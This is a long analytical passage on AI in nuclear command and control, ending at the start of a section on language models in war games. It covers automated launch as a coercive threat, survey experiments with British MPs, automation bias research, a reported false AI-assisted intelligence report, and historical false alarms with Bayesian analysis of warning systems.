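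Few specialists support automating nuclear launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think that AI can make nuclear deterrence more stable in many ways, but they still insist on a human in the loop for choosing targets and using the weapons, because they want accountable people to make the moral judgement. Others object that the system might fail or that an enemy might hack it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a series of war games with officers, officials and academics from several countries, and gave some groups a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it went on to launch a nuclear attack. A state that relied on software to retaliate would give a rival a strong reason to look for such a weakness.

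The argument about lost time also doesn't quite support Lowther and McGiffin's conclusion. A system can save time only by acting on a warning, before any warhead lands, which makes every false alarm a possible launch. A system that waits for an actual explosion, as Perimeter did, avoids most false alarms but doesn't need to be fast. It needs rockets and radios that survive the attack, and a person or machine to use them. Better-protected communications and delegated authority would meet those needs while leaving the decision to a person, at least in a country whose leaders trust their generals.

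Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a general might hesitate. By the time he had to decide, deterrence would have failed, his country would be in ruins, and firing back would save nobody, so he might decline to kill tens of millions of people for no purpose. Many people would consider that the best reason to leave the decision to a human. But a strategist would worry that an enemy who expects the general to hesitate has less to fear. The same problem affects every nuclear threat that would be senseless to carry out.

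### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose a nuclear-armed state invades a small neighbour and threatens to use nuclear weapons against anyone who helps. If a helper could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons after being hit, carrying out the threat would destroy the invader, so the helper has reason to ignore it. President de Gaulle raised the same doubt about an ally's promise when he asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the historical record and found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 1999 Kargil War, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

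Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War strategy, proposed a way round this. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die as well. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, and the other may give in to get him to step back. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener only has to persuade the other side that he has made disaster more likely, not that he would choose it.

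Herman Kahn, another strategist of the period, used the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, because the other driver then knows he is the only one who can still swerve.

Leaders have tried to bind themselves in milder ways, such as making public threats, delegating authority to officers and keeping missiles ready to fire. In each case a person still has to choose to launch. A computer would remove that choice because it will carry out a suicidal instruction as readily as any other, unless someone programs it to weigh the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz add that people would still have to build the system, turn it on and refrain from overriding it.

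### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to show how little automation might be needed. It gives the gain or loss for the invader (the "threatener") and the nuclear-armed helper (the "defender"), assuming that any launch leads to retaliation.

| Outcome | Defender | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Defender concedes | −10 | +10 |
| Defender intervenes, no launch | +5 | 0 |
| Defender intervenes, launch | −1,000 | −1,000 |
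| Accidental launch | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If a person controls the launch, the threatener can still choose not to launch after the defender intervenes. It ends up with 0 if it holds back and loses 1,000 if it launches. The defender can expect a sensible leader to hold back, so it intervenes and gains 5.

Let p be the probability that an automatic system launches when the defender intervenes. Intervening is then worth 5(1 − p) − 1,000p on average, and conceding is worth −10. Conceding is better if 5 − 1,005p is less than −10, which is true when p is greater than 15/1,005, or about 1.5%. Even a small chance of launch is therefore enough to make conceding the better choice, because being struck is so much worse than giving way.

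Let a be the probability that the automated system launches by mistake while it is switched on. If the defender is sure to concede, the threatener's expected value is 10 − 1,000a, compared with 0 for making no threat. Automation is therefore better than making no threat only if a is below 1%.

The example so far assumes that the defender will concede, but there is some chance, q, that it intervenes anyway, perhaps because its government doesn't believe the threat or puts honour before safety. If the machine is certain to fire, like Kahn's driver without a wheel, the threatener's expected gain, ignoring accidents, is 10(1 − q) − 1,000q, which is positive only if q is below about 1%. If the machine has only a 2% chance of firing, the defender still does better by conceding, but the threatener's average loss if the defender intervenes falls from 1,000 to 20. The threat is then worth making if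 q is below a third. A small, deliberate risk of the kind Schelling described is therefore much better for the threatener than total commitment, although a launch system with a 2% chance of firing would be hard to build and harder to explain to the other side.

Different numbers would move these thresholds but would not change the direction of the argument. If the defender lost 100 by conceding, for example, p would have to exceed about 10%. Now suppose that engineers reduce the risk of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. The threatener's expected result, if the defender concedes, rises from −10 to +5, so the threat becomes worth making even though nobody's moral views have changed. More reliable AI therefore removes the main practical objection to automation and makes it more tempting to use automation for coercion.

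This reasoning has two limits. First, a leader would have to know that the risk of failure was below 1%, and being 95% confident of that would take about 300 realistic trials without a failure. There have been far too few real nuclear crises to provide that many. Second, the other state can automate too. If both do so before either notices, neither can back down, and both end up at war by following the same reasoning that made automation attractive. Each state therefore has a reason to automate before its rival does, and so to rush a system that especially needs patient testing.

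### The experiment on British MPs and citizens

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Britain has nuclear weapons and would probably play a large part in defending Estonia.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO missile or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is on. Respondents then said how likely they thought Russia was to use a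 nuclear weapon if NATO attacked with missiles or strike aircraft, and whether they would support such an attack.

In the first experiment, the automated version stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence and its counterpart in the human version from the two later experiments because a real system might have an override. Members of the public each read one version, while the MPs read both in random order because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

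| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
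| Belief in an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The first experiment supports the theory well. Automation made the threat more believable and raised the share of people who "strongly opposed" crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. The researchers had expected automation to backfire by making people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference on any of these, possibly because a nuclear threat, automated or not, had already shifted opinion about as far as it could.

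The MPs' answers are more important and harder to interpret. They put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to support intervention when the threat was automated. A state making the threat would want that result, but the theory predicts that automation deters by making a launch seem more likely, which it didn't do here. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimate when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, or that they thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them.

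The effect on MPs was also small. Nine percentage points of 117 people is ten or eleven MPs, and on the seven-point scale used for the original answers, the difference was 0.18 of a point. Schwartz and Horowitz report that MPs also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making that warning explicitly nuclear, with Putin still in charge, raised their opposition by 0.39 of a point, about twice as much as automating it did. But automation accounted for most of the fall in the share of MPs who supported crossing the line. A government that wanted to frighten British MPs might therefore get much of the benefit from an explicit nuclear threat without automation, depending on which measure one trusts.

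The researchers think the public's fear of accidents could also help the state making the threat, since a defender who fears an accident may give in to avoid one. This holds only if that state switches the machine off once the defender gives in. If Russia left it on to guard its gains, the defender would face the same danger as before.

Some limits come from the design. MPs who read both versions could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although earlier studies cited in the paper suggest this seldom changes answers much. The scenario had only one target country and one threatener, which had a record of nuclear threats and a history of partly automated launch. Few MPs would advise a prime minister in such a crisis. The invented payoffs in the worked example don't describe the MPs, because anyone with those payoffs who saw a 39% chance of a nuclear strike would have conceded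 at once, whoever controlled the launch. The MPs who still wanted to help Estonia must have thought much more was at stake, or had reasons the calculation leaves out.

### Getting a rival to believe it

The respondents were certain that the automatic system existed, which no real government would be. Kahn's driver throws his steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver can see it, but a state has no comparable way to show the other side its software. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates but can't prove it to a driver who has torn out the wheel and is still holding it inside the car, so that he has lost the ability to steer and gained nothing.

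Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think it would be very difficult for a state to prove that it had automated its nuclear launch, because it is unlikely to show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. They think a rival might still believe the claim in some circumstances. A leader who is losing a conventional war may seem desperate enough to automate, an autocrat who distrusts his army may seem to have a motive, and intercepted messages or human spies may confirm the claim. A public announcement might also be believed because the leader would lose some reputation if it turned out to be false. They also suggest that a state might demonstrate the system in a test, or deliberately leave its rivals unsure.

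Deliberate uncertainty about whether the machine is on could work, since the defender in the example needs to see only a 1.5% chance of a launch. If the machine would certainly fire once it was on, a 1.5% chance that it was on would be enough. But this also makes bluffing attractive, because a leader who can get a concession by claiming to have automated has little reason to run the risks of doing it. Defenders would know this and discount the claim, though perhaps not entirely.

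A bluffing leader would announce that he had automated nuclear launch while keeping control of the weapons himself. He would comply with the human-control norm in practice but still damage it, because a rival that couldn't tell he was bluffing might respond by actually automating its own launches.

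## Can human control remain in name while machines shape the decision?

A leader can have less control over his nuclear weapons than he believes. If software filters the reports that reach him, sets how alarming they look and drafts the responses he chooses from, he may order a launch that he would have refused with a fuller picture. He would sincerely think he had made the decision, and his government would not have renounced the norm of human control. Human control is nominal when a person approves a launch but lacks the time, information or independence to refuse it.

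If human control comes to exist in name only, the most likely cause is decision-support software, which gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for the person who decides. The sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima doesn't cover this software, and the broader 2022 promise covers only what a government considers "critical". Armed forces also adopt such software through small upgrades, such as a new tracking program one year and a tool that drafts briefings the next.

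### From the sensor to the leader

A warning begins when a satellite or radar detects something hot or fast and a crew has to work out what it is. Software can help classify it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is probably a missile. The paper also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to search a sensor's readings for patterns that suggest a fault. The crew would still judge whether to believe the result. They can do that reasonably well if they see the doubtful tracks, but hardly at all if the program has removed them from the screen.

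Someone then has to combine the reports. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would merge data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. But a merged picture can hide disagreement between sensors. American warning crews look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. If they see only a score of 94%, they can't tell whether the satellite and the radar agreed or one of them detected nothing.

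Estimating intent is harder. Engineers can test a missile-classification program against thousands of known launches, but nobody has a comparable record of what governments meant by them. Lin therefore considers AI poorly suited to judging intent, and better suited to tasks with a clear right answer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that peacetime data may not resemble data from a crisis.

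Some invented numbers show how much depends on this judgement. Suppose that warning crews assess one launch a day and that, in quiet times, one in a million is an attack. Their software never misses an attack and raises a false alarm for one harmless launch in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of an attack. In a severe crisis, when one launch in a thousand might be an attack, the same alarm from the same software would mean a 91% chance. Only the political situation differs between the two cases, and a crew that reads "99.99% accurate" on a screen could easily forget to consider it.

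The last step before the decision is to draw up responses. Kimball expects pressure to let algorithms prepare a menu of "adaptive targeting" countermoves for leaders with little time. Lin argues that planners can check the targets a program suggests in advance, but not those it proposes during a crisis. A president who picks from a machine's menu still has a choice, but he may not learn which options the program ranked too low to show him, and he has to think of waiting himself if the menu leaves it out.

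AI can also affect the decision without being part of the nuclear system. The Arms Control Association describes software that recommends conventional strikes but gives too little weight to a target also serving the enemy's nuclear command. The enemy might take such a strike as the start of an attack on its arsenal. The leaders of both countries would still have full control of their nuclear weapons, but they would be in a crisis that neither had meant to start.

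### What armed forces are known to do

In March 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, made the clearest official statement about the present use of AI. In written testimony to Congress, quoted by Kimball, he said that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. This was a significant change of tense from a year earlier, when his predecessor told Congress that the command "will use" AI.

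The statement is less specific than it sounds. Correll named no warning or launch system that contains AI, and he linked its use to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Strategic Command employs planners, intelligence analysts and maintenance staff as well as the people who would brief a president. As of September 2025, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Both men could be right, because an analyst at headquarters can use AI on a report that later influences a nuclear decision, even if the AI program is not part of NC3.

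*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) also suggests that the nuclear part is small, "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to the use of AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 has continued. But the Pentagon also has a strategy for joining the command networks of all the services, with AI at the centre of the part called "make sense", according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon devise a framework for measuring progress on the wider project, so outsiders can't easily tell how far it has got.

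The table sorts American uses by the strength of the public evidence.

| Use of AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysing data at Strategic Command | In use, according to its commander |
| Cybersecurity of NC3 | Under way, according to Scharre and Depp |
| Intelligence analysis and planning in the Iran war | In use, outside the nuclear system |
| Telling missiles from false tracks | In development in 2024 |
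| Merging satellite, radar and other intelligence | Announced plan |
| Linking NC3 to the joint command network | Stated aim of Pentagon strategy |
| Ranking nuclear responses in a crisis | Speculation |

Much has been written about the last row. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, for example, outlines hypothetical groups of specialised models, one mapping how a conflict might escalate and another estimating military effectiveness. No official has described such a system in use.

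There is much less evidence about Russia and China. The Arms Control Association claimed in 2024 that both countries, like the United States, were installing AI-powered analysis and decision support in their nuclear and conventional command systems, but it named no Russian or Chinese system, and Shanahan's assessment a year later suggests otherwise. Lin's observation that nobody outside government knows how any country uses AI in nuclear command applies especially to these two, because their generals don't publish annual testimony to a legislature. It is reasonable to assume that both are experimenting, but it would be a mistake to cite their nuclear use of AI as an established fact, especially as a reason for the United States to hurry.

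### The report about a Chinese ship

A case from the Iran war shows how AI can indirectly shape a military decision. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. That September, the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

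*US military AI blunder*, Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's account, says an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report and stopped the operation.

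CNN relied on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to its questions. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion, since nobody knows how China would have reacted to the boarding. The second use of AI did as much harm as the first, because it made a mistaken guess look like a checked finding. None of the officers who prepared the boarding had decided to trust a chatbot, and most of them apparently didn't know that one was involved.

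Shanahan had warned the year before that nuclear decision-makers might not realize AI was influencing their picture of events. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. An American president who received a similar report during a nuclear crisis would still be keeping every pledge of human control. The officials who stopped the boarding had time for a second look, but a crew with three minutes to assess a missile warning would not.

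### How people treat a machine's advice

The officers in that case didn't know they were relying on AI, but people who do know often rely on it too much as well. In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with the aid caught only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they had learned that the gauges were always right.

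Training only partly protects people from bad machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

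Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the studies of automated launch described earlier, and Lauren Kahn ran the study closest to a military setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, to identify aircraft with or without advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' reliance on advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

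This pattern is worrying because of who would be on an emergency conference call. Warning crews can learn how a program behaves over years of daily use, but a president who has perhaps used a chatbot and attended a briefing or two is more likely to have the small amount of knowledge that goes with the most trust.

Experiments with language models have found similar effects. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. One problem required them to notice details in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to. A newer model might well solve the problem, but better software doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In an earlier experiment with 181 professional recruiters,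 Dell'Acqua found that those who received higher-quality AI advice put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those who received worse advice. People have little reason to keep checking a program that is nearly always right, so they are less likely to catch its rare errors.

### From an experiment to six minutes

None of these people had to decide about a nuclear war. Someone who answers a survey can usually take her time, has little training for the task and loses almost nothing if she is wrong. A leader under attack has less time, more training and far more to lose, and these differences don't all affect the decision in the same direction.

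Time pressure probably makes deference worse, since checking the machine's answer takes time. High stakes may reduce deference. Earlier research on algorithm aversion found that people become more cautious about trusting a program as the stakes rise, and a president told that millions will die might well distrust a computer more than a radiologist does. Other people on the call could correct the president's mistake, but they could also all be repeating what they had read on the same display.

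There are few real cases of soldiers relying on a computer to make a split-second decision, and they are not reassuring. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. They were trained soldiers in a real war and had strong reasons to avoid a mistake, but they also believed the missile was coming for them, which gave them a reason to fire quickly. In 1979, American officers had a few minutes longer to decide and didn't accept their computer's false warning.

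People check less when a tool is usually right, and this probably holds for nuclear decisions too, since no experiment suggests that a shortage of time would make them check more. The percentages measured in experiments probably don't carry over, so how often a national leader would accept a false warning remains unknown. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes an attempt to get closer to real conditions. At a European Leadership Network workshop, military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A larger version with timed decisions and deliberately wrong advice could measure how often people defer to a machine, which a workshop can't.

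### Accurate information and bad decisions

So far the trouble has come from false information, but Paul Slovic, who led the recent survey on a nuclear strike in Iran, and Herbert Lin think that true information could be dangerous too. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that AI could overwhelm decision-makers whose judgement is already weak.

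They begin with two human weaknesses that don't depend on computers. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims, so a million deaths can feel like little more than a number. The other is narrow attention, in which a vivid, immediate aim such as saving troops or stopping an attack can crowd out remote consequences such as famine and ruined hospitals around the world. McDermott (2026) discusses a similar tendency called the "prominence effect", along with overconfidence and two other biases, and considers authoritarian leaders especially free to act on them.

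In the Iran survey, 31.6% of respondents shown only a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians supported it, as did 27.6% of those shown only a strike that would kill two million. When Slovic and colleagues presented both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40% because the smaller one now looked moderate. All the casualty figures were accurate within the scenario, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not by itself lead a decision-maker to give suffering its proper weight.

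AI can worsen the problem by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them, because a leader short of attention is more likely to seize on the most vivid aim. A hypothetical exercise by Slovic and Lin begins with an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. Although nobody involved is malicious, an uncertain and worried official reads the movement as a possible sign of preparation.

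This part of the argument is plausible but untested. The survey's respondents used no AI, faced no flood of messages and could take their time, so their answers show how people misjudge accurate figures but not how overload affects them. A well-designed program might even reduce the load by removing repetition and presenting the few facts that matter. The survey does show that whoever chooses the options can influence the decision, because adding an option that hardly anyone wanted moved people towards nuclear use. Software that draws up a president's options could have the same effect by accident. So could a staff officer, though a colleague could ask the officer why he had included an option.

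### The case for AI in warning

Many specialists, including Chris McGuire in his ChinaTalk interview, would nevertheless use more AI in NC3, and their case is serious. Warning systems have failed because people loaded the wrong tape and because equipment broke. A program that recognised a faulty sensor would catch one kind of false alarm before anyone woke the president. In the example above, cutting the false alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would raise the chance that a peacetime alarm was real from 1% to 9%, and leaders would face 90% fewer false alarms.

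Software could also give the president more time. If it cut the crews' three-minute assessment to one minute, he could have eight minutes instead of six. He would benefit only if the staff gave him the extra two minutes and the faster assessment was as good. Since the main advisers often failed to join the call in time, the extra minutes might help more with getting a second person on the line than with the president's own thinking.

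A ban on all AI in NC3 would therefore give up benefits, and it would be hard to define because armed forces have used fixed-rule programs in warning systems for decades. It would also exclude uses that strengthen human control and play no part in the decision to launch. Lin mentions programs that could monitor the reliability of people with access to nuclear weapons and flag problems for a human to review, and others that could confirm a person's identity from patterns such as gait.

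But "better warning" can mean recognising false alarms, which calms a crisis, or finding an adversary's mobile launchers and submarines, which is more dangerous. Finding them may give one side days of warning while convincing the other that its weapons are no longer safe. Shanahan fears that states that lost confidence in their ability to retaliate would have more reason to strike first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that governments are unlikely to hand over the launch decision, and that the danger lies in arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

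One way to limit the risk is to let a program cast doubt on an alarm but not strengthen it. If the program wrongly dismissed a real attack, a country with submarines at sea might lose its silo missiles but could still retaliate, whereas wrongly confirming a false alarm might lead it to start a nuclear war. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike would find a missed attack much harder to accept. Even with this restriction, a crew that came to rely on the program to flag false alarms might treat any alarm it did not flag as confirmed, so automation bias would remain a problem.

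### Telling real control from nominal control

A person controls a launch decision only if a different judgement would change the outcome, and only if they could reach that judgement when the machine is wrong. A signature or a spoken order doesn't show that either is true. The table lists five proposed conditions for human control and ways a government could check them in exercises.

| Condition | What real control requires | A way to check it |
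|---|---|---|
| Time | The leader can ask a question and get an answer before deciding | Unannounced drills that count the minutes left after everyone has joined the call |
| Independent information | At least one important source has not passed through the same software | A planted error like the 1979 training tape |
| Knowledge of AI's part | Briefers can say which claims came from a program and how often it has been wrong | Questions to briefers during the drill |
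| A practised option to refuse | Waiting is on the menu, and the leader and his staff have rehearsed it | Some false alarms among the drills, without notice |
| Ability to do without | Crews can still assess a warning with the program off | Switching it off midway |

The second condition is stricter than it may look, because agreement between two reports means little if one is based on the other. The peacetime alarm described earlier had a 1% chance of being real. Suppose a separate source also reports an attack. If that source mistakes one harmless launch in a hundred for an attack, and its errors are unrelated to the first program's, the chance rises to about 50%. If the second report instead comes from an analyst who has read the first program's output, it adds nothing and the chance is still 1%, though a leader who hears both reports will probably feel surer. The false report on the Chinese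 ship would have passed a test that only counted how many people agreed, because many people were repeating it by the time officers were preparing the boarding.

Rehearsing refusal matters because a leader might have the legal right to decline a launch but never have seen anyone do it. Drills could also measure how much his judgement affects the decision. If he approved a launch in 95% of drills simulating a real attack and 90% of those simulating a false alarm, his judgement would make almost no difference, even if the procedure gave him the final decision. A leader who refused every time would also fail to distinguish the two, although his mistakes would be easier to survive. The leader himself would have to take part, since a stand-in's results reveal little about how he would behave.

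Lin has his own criteria for judging whether a particular use of AI is risky, including time for human review, outputs that people can check against known facts, and the ability to separate the program from the rest of the system. He weighs them together, and the more of them a use meets, the lower he considers the risk. This approach suits a decision about buying software better than the launch decision, where some conditions can't make up for others. Excellent information doesn't help a leader who has no time to consider it, and plenty of time doesn't help if everything he can consult comes from the same program.

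By these standards, human control of an American launch on warning was partly nominal before AI was involved. Removing all machine learning from NC3 would not lengthen the briefing, bring the missing advisers onto the call or change the script that Blair described. Giving up launch on warning would change more, because a president who planned to wait for proof of an attack would have time to discover that an alarm was false, whether the error came from a sensor, a chatbot or a training tape.

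## Do people make safer launch decisions than machines?

The most familiar practical argument for human control is that people have caught false alarms that would have led a machine to launch. A good enough machine could undermine this argument. The evidence about people comes mainly from a few incidents, while the evidence about machines now includes experiments in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

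### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. By most accounts, the warning computer rated the attack 99.9% certain. The radar had in fact detected the Moon rising over Norway. Its designers had expected echoes from objects a few thousand kilometres away, and nobody had programmed the computer to discard echoes from the Moon, which took more than two seconds to return. At the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, the Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for the UN General Assembly, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely, and the officers waited.

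In November 1979, a training tape filled NORAD's screens with a full-scale Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers meanwhile checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected anything, and rejected the alarm within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alerts. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he had to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Ground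 radars had detected nothing, although they could not have detected real missiles for several more minutes. He also admitted that he had been far from certain.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not get to the radar crew. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his military chiefs until the rocket's course showed it posed no threat to Russia. Some specialists doubt that he came close to ordering a launch, since a single rocket in a calm period was poor evidence of an attack.

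In all four cases, the people who held back did not yet know what had gone wrong. They relied on knowledge the warning system lacked, such as a leader's travel plans or a sense of how a war would start, or they checked the sensors again and waited. A machine that fired whenever the warning computer reported an attack with high confidence would probably have fired in 1960, 1979 and 1983. A system like Perimeter, which required signs of an explosion, would not have fired in any of the cases. The incidents are therefore good evidence against automating launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against automating retaliation.

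### Mistakes the world survived

These stories are famous partly because they ended well. If an officer in 1979 had believed the screens and a war had followed, few people would now be comparing the records of officers and computers. Governments may also have kept other false alarms secret, including some that people handled badly. Even without this selection problem, four correct judgements would prove little, because people with an even chance of getting each alarm wrong would still get all four right one time in sixteen.

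People also caused some of the alarms. Someone loaded a realistic training exercise into a working computer, someone failed to pass on a letter from Norway, and the engineers at Thule did not account for the Moon. Handing the launch decision to a machine would not prevent such mistakes, because people would still build it, load its data and maintain it. Even if the officers were only correcting their colleagues' mistakes, as a defender of automation could argue, automation would remove the people who might notice them.

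One way around the selection problem is to look at decisions where people survived to investigate the mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew expecting retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for an attack and shot it down, killing 176 people.

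These crews had little time, expected an attack and fired. Launch on warning would put a president in much the same position. The cases also have a selection problem. Crews who correctly hold fire rarely make the news, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these incidents. The stakes were also far lower than in a nuclear launch. Still, the machine was right in the case of the Vincennes, and the cases together make it hard to believe that human judgement becomes reliable under pressure.

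### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate system are false, as the earlier example of the warning crews showed. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

Chance of attack given an alarm = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm (the "prior"), d is the share of attacks the system detects, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of periods without an attack in which it raises an alarm. The table applies the formula to an ordinary system, with d = 99% and f = 0.1%, and to an improved system with one-hundredth the false-alarm rate.

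| Prior chance of attack | Chance that an alarm is real, with 0.1% false alarms | With 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% |

A launch decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would be 100 times as bad as waiting through a real attack. Launching is then better only if the chance of attack exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. An alarm from the ordinary system doesn't raise the chance that high for any prior in the table. An alarm from the improved system does if the prior is one in 100, but falls just short if it is one in 1,000. The prior therefore matters more to the decision when the sensors are better, because it can determine whether the leader should launch.

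No machine can learn the chance of a nuclear attack from data, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered one. If warning crews had assessed one launch a day for fifty years, they would have about 18,000 cases and no attacks. By a standard statistical rule, that record is consistent with any attack rate from zero to about one in 6,000. Even that range would describe only an average day. A leader needs to know the chance of an attack on a particular day, in a particular crisis, from a particular adversary, and there is no set of similar days from which to calculate it. Simulated crises don't help either, because their designers choose how often an attack happens in them.

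People can't learn the prior probability of an attack from data either, so this argument does not by itself favour them. When Slemon asked where Khrushchev was, he was in effect lowering that probability. The computer at Thule could not have checked this, but a language model with access to the news could, and it could also infer that nobody would begin a war with five missiles. People used context better than machines did in 1960 and 1983, but that advantage has shrunk. However, nobody could check whether the model's estimate, or a general's, was any good.

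### Language models in war games

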